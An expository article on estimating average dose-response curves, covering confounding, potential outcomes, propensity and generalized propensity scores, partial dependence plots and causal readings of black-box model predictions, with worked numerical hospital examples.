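# Estimating a feature's average response curve with propensity scores

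## Average response curves and confounding

An average response curve, also called a dose-response function, gives the mean outcome that a population would have at each value of one input if every member had that value. *Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Causal Inference with Continuous Treatments* (Choi, Tang and Li, 2026) lists drug dosage, exposure to political advertising, environmental exposure and the intensity of social programmes among its uses. An experimenter who assigned values at random could find the curve by averaging the outcomes at each value. In most data, however, patients, doctors, employers and circumstances determined who had which value, and people with high values usually differ from people with low values in other ways too. Confounding occurs when those other differences also affect the outcome, so that a plain average mixes their effects with the effect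 of the input.

### Potential outcomes and two different curves

The input T is the feature of interest, and Y is the outcome. The covariates X are the other variables recorded for each unit, which may be a person, a firm or a school. They describe the unit as it was before T took its value, such as a patient's age and earlier illnesses.

The potential outcome Y(t) is the outcome a unit would have if its feature were equal to t. Jerzy Neyman used the idea for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in the 1970s. Each unit has a potential outcome for every value of t, and together these form its response curve. The data show only one point on each curve, the one at the unit's actual feature value. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes estimating causal effects as in a sense a missing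 data problem, because the other points are missing for every unit.

Individual curves are therefore mostly out of reach, and the target is their average:

μ(t) = E[Y(t)]

Here E stands for the mean over the whole population, so the average response curve gives the mean outcome if every unit had the value t. The easiest curve to compute from data is the unadjusted curve E[Y | T = t], which is the mean outcome among only the units that actually had that value, a self-selected part of the population. Choi and colleagues note that the two curves generally differ because covariates may affect both the feature and the potential outcomes.

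The average response curve μ(t) can also be flat when the feature has strong effects on individuals, because those effects can cancel out. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins invent a population of twenty people, Zeus's extended family, and list whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average response is flat. But the transplant would kill six people and save six others.

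### A worked example

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a drug, at either a high or a low dose. Half of them are severely ill (C = 1) and half mildly ill (C = 0). Doctors give the high dose to severe cases with probability 0.8 and to mild cases with probability 0.2. The outcome Y is the number of days in hospital. The drug has no effect on Y, which averages 10 + 20C whatever the dose, or 30 days for severe cases and 10 for mild cases.

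| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (C = 1) | 400 patients, mean 30 | 100 patients, mean 30 |
| Mild (C = 0) | 100 patients, mean 10 | 400 patients, mean 10 |
| All patients | 500 patients, mean 26 | 500 patients, mean 14 |

The bottom row is the unadjusted curve, which has two points here. Among high-dose patients, 80% are severe, so their mean stay is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 days. Among low-dose patients, 20% are severe, so their mean stay is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 days. The twelve-day difference comes entirely from severity, but a reader of that row would attribute it to the high dose.

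The remedy, which epidemiologists call standardization, first compares patients within each severity group. The mean is 30 at both doses for severe patients and 10 at both doses for mild patients. Standardization then averages the group means, weighting each by the group's share of the whole population, which is one half. This gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 at both doses, so the true curve is flat at 20.

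The unadjusted and standardized means at the high dose combine the same two numbers, 30 and 10, and differ only in their weights. The unadjusted mean weights them 80 to 20, the mix of patients who received that dose, while standardization weights the two groups of patients 50 to 50 at every dose. If the doctors had chosen each patient's dose by coin toss, the mix would have been 50 to 50 at both doses, and the unadjusted curve would have been right.

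Confounding can also make an effect appear reversed. Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of cardiovascular death. The people who take it could then die at one and a half times the rate of those who don't, and a physician who trusted the raw comparison would withhold a drug that saves lives.

### What the adjustment assumes

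Averaging within groups and then across them recovers μ(t) under four conditions. The invented hospital satisfies all four by construction. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a unit whose feature equals t is its potential outcome Y(t). No interference means that a unit's outcome does not depend on other units' feature values. Unconfoundedness means that, among units with the same covariates, the feature's value is independent of the potential outcomes. Overlap means that every kind of unit in the population has some chance of having each feature value on the curve.

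Consistency is close to a tautology when "the feature equals t" means a single definite thing, but often it doesn't. If two surgeons perform the same transplant with different skill, a patient might survive under one and die under the other, so "the outcome with a transplant" has no single value. This isn't a problem if all versions of the treatment lead to the same outcome. The problem is harder to avoid when the feature describes a state, such as obesity, defined as a body mass index of 30 or more. Hernán and Robins argue that a phrase like "the effect of becoming obese" on heart attacks is too vague for quantitative causal inference. Similarly, a numeric feature in a dataset may look like a dose but not correspond to any particular intervention.

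Interference arises when units affect one another. A vaccine protects the neighbours of the person who receives it, and a pupil's results in an educational programme may depend on which classmates are also enrolled. Rosenbaum and Rubin mention units that compete for resources. In such cases, Y(t) is well defined for one unit only when the treatments of the others are also specified. Many papers include the assumption of no interference in consistency, as *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment* (2026) does, or combine it with the requirement of a single version of treatment under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption".

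With the conditions in place, the hospital calculation becomes a general formula. Imbens (2000), in *The role of the propensity score in estimating dose-response functions*, derives it in a few steps:

μ(t) = E[ E[Y(t) | X] ] = E[ E[Y(t) | T = t, X] ] = E[ E[Y | T = t, X] ]

The first expression splits the population mean into means for groups with the same covariates. The second restricts each group to its members with T = t, which unconfoundedness permits, and overlap guarantees that such members exist. For these members, consistency means that the potential outcome Y(t) equals the recorded outcome Y. The right-hand side therefore contains only observable quantities, which can in principle be estimated from data.

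### Why many covariates cause trouble

In practice, the inner mean is the hard part to estimate. The hospital example had one covariate with two values, so there were two groups. With P two-valued covariates there are 2^P groups, and each must contain units at every value of the feature. Ten such covariates give 1,024 groups.

Rosenbaum and Rubin illustrate their method with a study of coronary artery disease that compared bypass surgery with drug therapy in 1,515 patients and recorded 74 covariates. Even if each covariate had only two categories, grouping patients by all 74 would create about 2 × 10²² groups. Nearly all would be empty, and most of the rest would hold one patient, who had either surgery or drugs, so the two treatments could not be compared within the group.

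A regression model of Y on T and X avoids the problem of empty groups by using data from neighbouring ones, but this requires assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Zhao, van Dyk and Imai (2020), in *Propensity score-based methods for causal inference in observational studies with non-binary treatments*, report that researchers find the results sensitive to the choice of model, especially where the treated and untreated units differ substantially in their covariates. Flexible methods assume less about the shape but need far more data as the number of covariates grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

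### The propensity score for a feature with two values

Rosenbaum and Rubin found a way to replace the whole list of covariates with one number. Let T be 1 or 0. The propensity score is the probability that a unit has T = 1, given its covariates:

e(x) = Pr(T = 1 | X = x)

Their central result is that if adjusting for all of X removes confounding, adjusting for e(X) alone removes it too.

The argument begins with balance. Take all units with a score of 0.8, however much they differ in age, income or anything else in X. Each of them had the same 80% chance of T = 1, so within this set the covariates carry no further information about who had T = 1 and who had T = 0. It follows that the covariates have the same distribution on both sides. The potential outcomes come next. Under unconfoundedness, a unit's chance of T = 1 given its covariates and its potential outcomes is still just e(X). Averaging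 that chance over units that share a score of 0.8 gives 0.8, whatever their potential outcomes. Among units with equal scores, then, the feature is independent of the potential outcomes, and the formula above holds with e(X) in place of X:

μ(t) = E[ E[Y | T = t, e(X)] ]

In the hospital example, the score is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Grouping patients by score reproduces the severity groups, with means of 30 and 10 at both doses, and the average over the population is again 20. With a single two-valued covariate, grouping by score is no easier than grouping by the covariate itself.

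A second covariate shows the saving. Let half the patients in each severity group be old, let old age add 6 days to the stay, and let doctors take both facts into account:

| Patients (a quarter of the total each) | Chance of high dose | Mean stay at either dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and old | 0.8 | 36 |
| Severe and young | 0.5 | 30 |
| Mild and old | 0.5 | 16 |
| Mild and young | 0.2 | 10 |

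The unadjusted means are 26.9 days at the high dose and 19.1 at the low dose, while the true response is 23 at both. The four kinds of patient have only three distinct scores, because severe young patients and mild old ones both score 0.5. Their stays differ by 14 days, but pooling them doesn't bias the comparison. Half of each kind received each dose, so the mixture is the same at both doses and has a mean of 23. Averaging over the three scores gives 0.25 × 36 + 0.5 × 23 + 0.25 × 10 = 23.

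True propensity scores are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. For the heart patients, Rosenbaum and Rubin fitted a logit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict surgery from the covariates. They then sorted the patients by estimated score into five classes of 303. The top class contained 234 surgical patients and the bottom class 26. To measure balance, they computed an F statistic for each covariate. Before the sorting, this is the square of the usual t statistic for a difference between two means. The median F statistic over the 74 covariates fell from 10.9 before the sorting to 0.2 within the classes, and the largest fell from 51.8 to 3.6. This balance is better than we would expect from random assignment within each class.

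The five classes are coarse, so each still contains patients with somewhat different propensity scores, and some bias from the measured covariates may remain. The F statistics measure balance only on covariates the hospital recorded. The propensity score is also built only from recorded covariates, so it cannot make up for a missing one.

### From a probability to a density

Many features, such as a dose in milligrams or a person's income, can take any value in a range, and the definition of e(x) doesn't work for them. The probability that a patient's dose is exactly 14 milligrams is zero for every patient, so it can't distinguish those who tend to have doses near 14 from those who rarely do. Hernán and Robins point out that overlap also fails if one states it in terms of such probabilities.

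A conditional density solves this. It is the chance that T falls in a narrow interval around t, divided by the interval's width, as the width shrinks towards zero. If the density at 14 milligrams is 0.05 for one patient and 0.01 for another, the first has roughly a 5% chance of a dose between 13.5 and 14.5 milligrams, and the second roughly 1%.

When T has two values, e(x) gives the probability of both, since the chance of T = 0 is 1 − e(x). When T is continuous, the density at one value does not determine the density at other values, as Choi and colleagues observe. Suppose two patients' doses follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 4 milligrams, one centred on 10 and the other on 18. Their densities at 14 are equal, but at 18 the second patient's is about seven times the first's. *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments* (Hirano and Imbens, 2004) therefore defines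 the generalized propensity score as a function of both the feature value and the covariates, r(t, x), so that each point on the curve has its own score.

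## The model's output and the outcome in the world

The outcome Y in a response curve can be a recorded event, such as a death or a house sale, or the number that a predictive model returns for each unit. Both curves plot an average against the feature, but they measure different things. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a case in which the two differed. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The reason was a policy of admitting asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Changing "asthma" from no to yes therefore lowers the model's predicted risk, but acquiring asthma would not make a patient safer. In his 2024 talk *Causal Perspectives*, Qingyuan Zhao distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining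 the real world.

### Partial dependence

The usual picture of how a model responds to one input is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. Let f̂(t, x) be a fitted model's prediction for a unit with feature value t and covariates x. Partial dependence is the average prediction when every unit has the value t and keeps its own covariates:

PD(t) = E[ f̂(t, X) ]

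To estimate it from n units, an analyst overwrites the feature column with t, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions:

PD(t) ≈ (1/n) × [ f̂(t, X₁) + … + f̂(t, Xₙ) ]

Repeating this over a grid of values gives the curve. Without the averaging, each row has its own curve, called an individual conditional expectation curve. These curves show whether the response differs between units.

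Suppose a model predicts 10 + 20C days for the patients in the first hospital example, where C indicates severe illness. Its partial dependence is 20 at both doses, the same as the standardized curve, because each average includes all 1,000 patients.

If the model is fixed, the only error in the estimate comes from having a sample of covariates instead of the whole population. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that the resulting variance equals the variance of the individual predictions at t, divided by n. An analyst who wants the partial dependence of the true regression function E[Y | T, X] also faces the model's bias and its variation from one training sample to the next. In one of their simulations, with 1,250 rows and deliberately overfitted boosted trees, most of the curve's variance came from refitting the model.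 The total variance was 0.086, of which the averaging step accounted for only 0.003. Averaging the curves of five models from cross-validation cut the total to 0.046. The variance from refitting matters to someone using the model to learn about hospital stays, though not to someone describing one particular model.

### The back-door formula

The computer scientist Judea Pearl published a formula in 1993 for computing the effect of an intervention from observational data:

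E[Y | do(T = t)] = E[ E[Y | T = t, X] ]

Here do(T = t) means an intervention that sets the feature to t for everyone, so the left-hand side is the average response curve μ(t) in another notation. The right-hand side is the standardization formula that Imbens derived from unconfoundedness and overlap. Zhao and Hastie noticed that replacing the inner mean with the fitted model f̂(t, X) gives the formula for partial dependence.

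Pearl's formula holds when the covariates meet his back-door criterion, which uses a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. No covariate may be an effect of T, and the covariates must block every path between T and Y that begins with an arrow into T. Roughly speaking, each such path represents a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Choosing covariates that block all of these paths can be difficult.

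Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for reading a partial dependence plot causally. The model must predict well, so that f̂ is close to the true relationship. The analyst must know enough about the causal structure to argue that the back-door criterion holds. The analyst also needs a suitable plotting tool, such as partial dependence or the individual curves. Causal knowledge is the hardest requirement to meet, since people who collect data for prediction usually choose inputs for accuracy and give little thought to which variable causes which.

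Zhao and Hastie's main example uses house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that nitric oxide concentration does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or distance to the city, and that these inputs block all the back-door paths. Partial dependence plots from three types of model suggest that prices hardly change as pollution rises until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses, which a designed study can then test.

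### When the outcome is the model's own output

The difficulty with confounding disappears if the question is about the model itself. The argument has four steps:

1. The outcome is the model's output, and the model is a fixed function of its inputs. So Y = f(T, X), where X contains every input other than T.
2. If T changes and the other inputs stay as they are, a unit's potential outcome is Y(t) = f(t, X).
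3. Among units with the same covariates x, Y(t) is the same number, f(t, x), for all of them. A constant is independent of everything, including T, so unconfoundedness holds by construction.
4. If the analyst can also run the model on any inputs, she can compute f(t, X) for every unit in the data. The average is μ(t) for those units, with nothing left to estimate.

Zhao makes the third step in his talk. The step holds no matter how strongly T and X are correlated or what caused them. It also holds if the model adds random noise to its output, provided the noise is unrelated to T.

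The fourth step makes a propensity score unnecessary. The score compensates for unobserved potential outcomes, but here the analyst can get every one of them by querying the model. Using the score anyway means discarding all but one output per unit and estimating the rest of the curve.

The second hospital example, with severity and age, shows how a wrong score model can distort the curve. Suppose the stays in that table are the predictions of a model f that ignores the dose. Running f on all the patients at each dose gives a flat curve at 23 days. Now suppose an analyst works only from the recorded doses and predictions, and fits a score model that leaves out age. The scores become 0.65 for severe cases and 0.35 for mild ones. Within each severity group the high-dose patients are older on average, so the adjusted curve is 24.0 days for the high dose and 22.0 for the low. A correct score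 model would have given 23 at both doses, but the analyst could have got the same result without scores by running f at each dose.

Step 4 doesn't require overlap, because f returns a number for any combination of inputs. That number may not mean much, though, if the combination never occurs in the data.

### Logged predictions and real events

An outside auditor of a credit-scoring system may receive only a table of past applicants with their inputs and scores. She can't run the model, so step 4 fails. If the table contains every input, the first three steps still hold and unconfoundedness is guaranteed. But she has to estimate the curve from the outputs at the recorded values, and a propensity score may help with this. Overlap now matters too, because if no applicant with covariates x has the value t, the table provides no direct evidence about f(t, x).

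The guarantee also fails if the table omits an input that the model uses. In the hospital example, an auditor whose table had no age column would estimate the curve at 24.0 and 22.0 days, even with a perfect model of the columns she had.

The first step of the argument fails when the outcome is a real event, because an event has causes that nobody recorded. Zhao therefore writes the outcome as Y = f(T, X, E), where E stands for those causes. Units with the same covariates can have different potential outcomes, and unconfoundedness fails if E is related to T. Access to a fitted model does not help, because the analyst can query f̂ but not the process that produced the event.

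*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses five small simulated examples to show how far a feature's usefulness for prediction can differ from its effect on the outcome. In one, the outcome causes the feature. The feature scores high on SHAP, a popular measure of how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, but changing it would not change the outcome. In another, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. Its SHAP score is low because the model can rely on the second feature, although changing the first would have a large effect on the outcome.

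To address this, they trained a neural network on synthetic tables with known causal effects to estimate the effect of every feature in a new table. They tested it on 200 new simulated datasets of each type. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects for linear data, but only 0.74 for linear data with hidden confounders. The method therefore still depends on causal assumptions, which enter through the choice of training examples. If several causal structures fit a table equally well but imply different effects, even an ideally trained network would return an average of those effects, weighted by how common each structure was in training.

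### Features that summarize raw inputs

Many models take inputs that mean little individually, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The pixels completely determine the prediction, so nothing confounds the relationship between the two. But a radiologist wants to know how the prediction depends on a finding such as effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Effusion affects the prediction only by changing the pixels. Other findings change them too, and a single disease may produce several findings at once.

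Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, show that confounding returns in this setting. A list of human-level features can easily leave out one that affects the prediction. If the omitted feature is also related to one on the list, it acts as an unmeasured confounder.

Sani and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars, and generated the images so that a horizontal bar made a triangle more likely. Then they removed horizontal bars from the list of recorded features. Triangles were correlated with the output, so a method that ignored hidden confounding would have rated them as important. The researchers instead applied FCI, an algorithm that infers possible causal diagrams from patterns of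 conditional independence and allows for hidden common causes. It correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output, and triangles as linked to the output only through something missing from the list.

The method gave plausible answers on real images. For a network that classified birds, the most stable candidate causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia detector, they were effusion, infiltration and collapsed lung tissue. The true causes of these networks' outputs are unknown, so only the simulation tests whether the method identifies them correctly. FCI produces a diagram of likely causes rather than a response curve, but it needs only the logged predictions and the annotated features, so an auditor can use it without access to the model.

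An analyst with query access can sometimes avoid the problem by editing the raw input. Sani and colleagues describe a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's image-labelling service labelled "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the skin beige, the label changed to "monocular". The edit was in effect an intervention on skin colour. Adding an effusion to an X-ray without changing anything else is harder, and a real effusion might come with other findings. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) explains predictions by such concepts, but requires a reliable causal model of how the concepts influence one another, which it acknowledges can be hard to obtain.

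### Direct and total effects

Step 2 of the argument assumed that the other inputs stay as they are when T changes. In reality, changing one input may change others. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, illustrate this with parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, which they simulate from three equations:

P is uniform between 0 and 1.5

F = 2P³ + noise

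S = F − P² + noise

Income raises salary by raising school funding, but with funding held fixed it lowers salary. Suppose a model predicts salary S from income P and funding F, and matches the third equation exactly. Its partial dependence on P keeps each unit's funding at the recorded value. Those values average 1.69, so the curve is 1.69 − p². If funding responds to income, the average prediction at income p is 2p³ − p².

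| Parental income | Partial dependence (funding kept at recorded values) | Total dependence (funding responds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.56 | 4.50 |

The two curves run in opposite directions, although both correctly describe the same model. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always shows what they call natural direct dependence, which is how the prediction responds to one input when all the others keep their recorded values. The theorem applies to the prediction, but not necessarily to the outcome. When they fitted a random forest to the simulated data, its partial dependence on income rose, while the true direct effect on salary falls.

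To draw the total curve, Loftus and colleagues add a causal model of the inputs. For each unit and each value t, the causal model simulates what the other inputs would have been, and the predictive model then runs on the simulated inputs. The total curve therefore depends on the causal model. If income and funding only shared a common cause, raising income would not change funding, and the total curve would be the same as the direct one. Querying the salary model can't show whether this is the case, because the model takes its inputs as given. When the causal structure is in doubt, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves from several candidate models.

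The same reversal appears in real data. In data on proteins in human cells, Loftus and colleagues found that the predicted level of one protein fell as another protein, PKA, increased when the other inputs were held fixed, but rose when those inputs responded to PKA. In the Boston data, average house prices rise with distance from the employment centres. Zhao and Hastie found the opposite trend with the other attributes held fixed, which suggests that buyers pay more to live near the centres if the areas are otherwise alike.

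The right curve depends on what the analyst wants to know. A regulator checking for discrimination may need the total curve, since partial dependence misses any disparity that passes through other inputs.

### A curve without a fitted model

Partial dependence also varies with the choice of model. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Technical Report: Partial Dependence through Stratification*, plotted rent against the number of bathrooms for 10,000 New York apartments and got starkly different curves from a random forest, boosted trees, a linear regression and a neural network. They propose a method, StratPD, that works from the recorded outcomes and uses no model's predictions:

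1. Fit a decision tree to the outcome using only the covariates, without T. Each leaf of the tree then contains units with similar covariates. The tree's predictions play no further part.
2. Within each leaf, sort the units by T and compute the average outcome at each distinct value. Between neighbouring values, divide the change in the outcome by the change in T. If patients in a leaf average 12 days in hospital at 10 milligrams and 14 days at 20, the slope over that interval is 0.2 days per milligram.
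3. At each value t, average the slopes from all the intervals that contain it.
4. Accumulate the average slopes from the lowest value of T upwards. The curve starts at zero, so it shows changes in the outcome and not its level.

Parr and Wilson tested the approach on 2,000 simulated people whose weight depended on height, education and pregnancy. Half the women were pregnant, and pregnancy added 40 pounds. Partial dependence on a random forest put the effect at 30 pounds, because it required the forest to predict the weight of pregnant men. The training data contained none. A version of StratPD for categories gave the correct 40 pounds. It compares pregnant people only with non-pregnant people in the same leaf, so a leaf that contains only men doesn't affect the result.

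StratPD also does not average over the whole population as μ(t) does, because it drops leaves in which T does not vary. The curve describes only the remaining units, so it can differ from the average response curve when the effect differs between kinds of unit. Large leaves mix units with different covariate values, which reintroduces confounding, while small leaves may contain a single value of T and provide no slope. If one covariate is almost a copy of T, then T is nearly constant within each leaf and the curve may be flat.

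When the outcome is a real event, unconfoundedness is still needed even without a fitted model, because the tree can group units only by covariates in the data. It groups them by the covariates that predict the outcome, rather than by those that predict the feature, as a propensity score does.

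## The generalized propensity score and its two steps

With a continuous feature, each unit has a different propensity score at every feature value, so an analyst has to know which one to adjust for. Imbens solved this problem in 2000 for features with a finite number of values, and Hirano and Imbens extended his solution to continuous features in 2004. Their method first regresses the outcome on each unit's feature value and its score at that value. It then recomputes every unit's score at the feature value of interest and averages the regression's predictions at that value over the population. According to *Balancing Covariates for Continuous Treatments by Exploiting Continuity* (Sengupta and Imai, 2026), researchers with a continuous treatment still typically start from this score.

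### One function, two scores

The generalized propensity score is the conditional density of the feature given the covariates:

r(t, x) = f(t | x)

The method uses this function in two ways. A unit's received score, R = r(T, X), uses the unit's own feature value T. The level-specific score, r(t, X), uses a chosen value t and can be computed for every unit, whatever its own feature value. Hirano and Imbens use the name "generalized propensity score" only for R.

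The two patients from the earlier example have normally distributed doses, centred on 10 milligrams for patient A and 18 for patient B. Suppose A receives 14 milligrams and B receives 18.

| | Score at 10 mg | Score at 14 mg | Score at 18 mg | Dose received | Received score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 14 mg | 0.060 |
| Patient B | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 18 mg | 0.100 |

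The data contain one outcome for each patient, at the dose she received. But an analyst with a score model can compute her score at every dose, because her scores depend only on her covariates. The second step of the method relies on this.

The scores in the table are densities per milligram, so they would be a thousand times larger if doses were measured in grams. The choice of unit doesn't affect the theory. Moodie and Stephens (2010), in *Estimation of dose–response functions for longitudinal data using the generalised propensity score*, note that any one-to-one function of the score balances the covariates equally well, so an analyst can also work with its logarithm.

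### Balance at one value

Collect all the units whose score at t equals some number r. Their covariates may differ widely, but each had the same density at t. Among these units, then, the covariates are no help in predicting which ones have the feature value t. Hirano and Imbens write this property, "loosely speaking", as

X ⊥ 1{T = t} | r(t, X)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and 1{T = t} equals 1 for units with the value t and 0 for all others. The statement is loose because a continuous feature equals t exactly with probability zero. The precise version uses densities:

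f(t | X, r(t, X)) = f(t | r(t, X)) = r(t, X)

The expression on the left equals f(t | X) because a unit's covariates determine its score. The middle expression averages r(t, X) over units with the same score at t, so it equals that score. Both steps follow from the definition of the score and don't require unconfoundedness. Replacing "T = t" with "T lies within a small distance of t" makes this more concrete. Wu, Mealli and colleagues (2020), in *Matching on Generalized Propensity Scores with Continuous Exposures*, build their theory on such an interval, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

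The balance holds only at the dose where the analyst evaluated the score. Patients A and B both score 0.060 at 14 milligrams, so they are equally likely to receive a dose close to 14, but B is much more likely than A to receive a dose close to 18. Among patients who share a score at 14, the covariates are unrelated to whether a patient receives about 14 milligrams, but they still help predict which dose she receives otherwise. Moodie and Stephens describe the score as making dose and covariates conditionally independent, which is a stronger claim than Hirano and Imbens prove and is false for these two patients.

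The distinction disappears when the feature has two values, because a patient who doesn't receive the high dose must receive the low one.

### Unconfoundedness given the score

Balance concerns only the covariates. To draw conclusions about outcomes, Hirano and Imbens assume weak unconfoundedness, which means that for each value t separately, Y(t) is independent of T given X. Rosenbaum and Rubin made the stronger assumption that, given X, treatment is independent of all the potential outcomes jointly. Imbens thinks the two assumptions differ little in substance. The weak form is enough for an average response curve because each point μ(t) involves only one potential outcome.

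Hirano and Imbens's first theorem is that if weak unconfoundedness holds given the covariates, it also holds given the score. For every t,

f(t | r(t, X), Y(t)) = f(t | r(t, X))

Among units with the same score at t, in other words, those with a high Y(t) are neither more nor less likely to have the feature value t than those with a low Y(t). The proof shows that both sides equal the score:

1. Take all the units with r(t, X) = r. Each has density r at t, so the density for the whole group is an average of identical numbers, which is r. This is the right-hand side.
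2. Within that group, take only the units whose potential outcome Y(t) equals some number y. Their mix of covariates may differ from the rest of the group's, since covariates can affect outcomes.
3. Consider the units in this smaller group with covariates x. By weak unconfoundedness, the potential outcome gives no further information about T beyond what x gives, so their density at t is still r(t, x).
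4. All the units in the smaller group have r(t, x) = r. The average over them is therefore r again, whatever their mix of covariates. This is the left-hand side.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's proof for two treatments follows the same pattern. The argument works because the group's members all still have the same score after conditioning on the outcome, even if that changes which covariates are common among them.

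### Conditioning, then averaging

The second theorem turns this result into a way to compute the curve. Let β(t, r) be the mean recorded outcome among units with feature value t and received score r:

β(t, r) = E[Y | T = t, R = r]

This is an ordinary regression function of two observable variables. Hirano and Imbens prove that, under weak unconfoundedness,

(i) β(t, r) = E[Y(t) | r(t, X) = r]

(ii) μ(t) = E[β(t, r(t, X))]

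The proof has four steps:

1. Start with the units that have T = t and R = r. By consistency, their recorded outcome Y is Y(t), so β(t, r) = E[Y(t) | T = t, R = r].
2. For these units, the received score r(T, X) and the level-specific score r(t, X) are the same number, because T = t. So β(t, r) = E[Y(t) | T = t, r(t, X) = r].
3. The condition T = t now makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, the density of Y(t) at y among units with T = t and r(t, X) = r is its density among all units with r(t, X) = r, multiplied by the ratio f(t | Y(t) = y, r(t, X) = r) / f(t | r(t, X) = r). By the first theorem, this ratio is 1. Dropping the condition gives part (i).
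4. Part (i) supplies the mean of Y(t) for each group of units with the same score at t. Together these groups make up the population, so averaging their means, weighted by group size, gives the population mean of Y(t). This is part (ii).

The denominator in step 3 equals r, so the argument fails for units whose score at t is zero, meaning they could never have had the value t.

The proof also shows why the method needs both scores. The regression can use only recorded outcomes, and each unit's outcome is recorded only at the value the unit has, where its score is R. The average is over every unit's potential outcome at t, including units that had some other value, so it uses each unit's score at t.

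In practice, the true score is unknown and an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model of the feature given the covariates, and compute each unit's received score from it.
2. Regress the outcome on the feature and the received score. The fitted function is an estimate of β.
3. Choose a value t. For every unit, compute the score at t, and insert t and that score into the fitted function.
4. Average the results over all the units. This is the estimate of μ(t).
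5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of t to trace the curve.

The last two theoretical operations are conditioning, which corresponds to step 2, and averaging, which corresponds to steps 3 and 4. Hirano and Imbens first applied the procedure to lottery winners, with the size of the prize as the feature.

Moodie and Stephens see the main benefit in the outcome model, which only has to describe how the outcome depends on the feature and the score, rather than on the feature and a long list of covariates. But the score model still has to include all the covariates, and Sengupta and Imai point out that a conditional density is hard to estimate and that the analyst can easily choose the wrong model for it. The shape of β may also be hard to guess, and Zhao and colleagues found in simulations that a regression with the wrong shape can bias the curve. One alternative is to specify the shape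 of μ(t) directly and use the score to weight the observations.

### The two steps in the hospital

The first hospital example is small enough to check by hand. Severe patients score 0.8 at the high dose and 0.2 at the low dose, and mild patients the reverse. With only two doses, the scores are probabilities and not densities, but the theorem is the same. The conditioning step gives four means:

| Dose | Received score R | Who they are | Mean stay β |
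|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 400 severe patients | 30 days |
| High | 0.2 | 100 mild patients | 10 days |
| Low | 0.8 | 400 mild patients | 10 days |
| Low | 0.2 | 100 severe patients | 30 days |

In the averaging step for the high dose, each of the 500 severe patients has a score of 0.8 and is counted as 30 days, including the 100 who had the low dose. Each of the 500 mild patients has a score of 0.2 and is counted as 10 days, so the average is 20 days. For the low dose, severe patients have a score of 0.2 and mild patients 0.8, but they are counted as the same numbers of days as before, so the average is again 20. The curve is flat, as it should be for a drug that has no effect.

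Imbens warns against averaging over the received scores instead, as do Hirano and Imbens. In the hospital, 800 of the 1,000 patients have a received score of 0.8. Averaging β over R gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 days at the high dose and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 days at the low dose. These are the unadjusted means, so in this case the mistake undoes the whole adjustment.

It is also tempting to read an effect directly from β, by comparing patients with the same received score and different doses. At R = 0.8, the high-dose patients stay 30 days and the low-dose patients 10, which suggests that a useless drug adds 20 days. The comparison fails because the high-dose patients with R = 0.8 are severe cases and the low-dose patients with R = 0.8 are mild ones. Imbens gives the general formula. For two values t and s,

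β(t, r) − β(s, r) = E[Y(t) | r(t, X) = r] − E[Y(s) | r(s, X) = r]

The two means on the right describe different groups of units, so their difference is not the effect of anything.

With two doses, this is easy to fix because the scores at the high and low doses add up to 1. The patients who score 0.8 at the high dose are the same people who score 0.2 at the low dose, so comparing β(high, 0.8) with β(low, 0.2) gives 30 − 30 = 0, the correct effect for severe patients. Rosenbaum and Rubin's comparisons within groups of equal propensity scores work this way, and each one has a causal meaning. With three or more feature values, a unit's score at t no longer determines its score at s, so a causal comparison between t and s would have to hold both scores constant.

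### A continuous example

Hirano and Imbens illustrate their method with an artificial example in which every quantity has an exact formula. It has one covariate X, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its density is exp(−x). Given X, the feature T is exponential with rate X. Its mean is 1/X, so units with a large X tend to have a small T. The potential outcome Y(t) is normally distributed around

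E[Y(t) | X] = t + X exp(−tX)

with a variance of 1, and weak unconfoundedness holds. Averaging over the distribution of X gives the true curve:

μ(t) = t + ∫ x exp(−tx) exp(−x) dx = t + 1/(1 + t)²

The integral runs from zero to infinity, as do those below. The curve starts at 1, falls to about 0.89 near t = 0.26, and then rises, approaching the straight line t.

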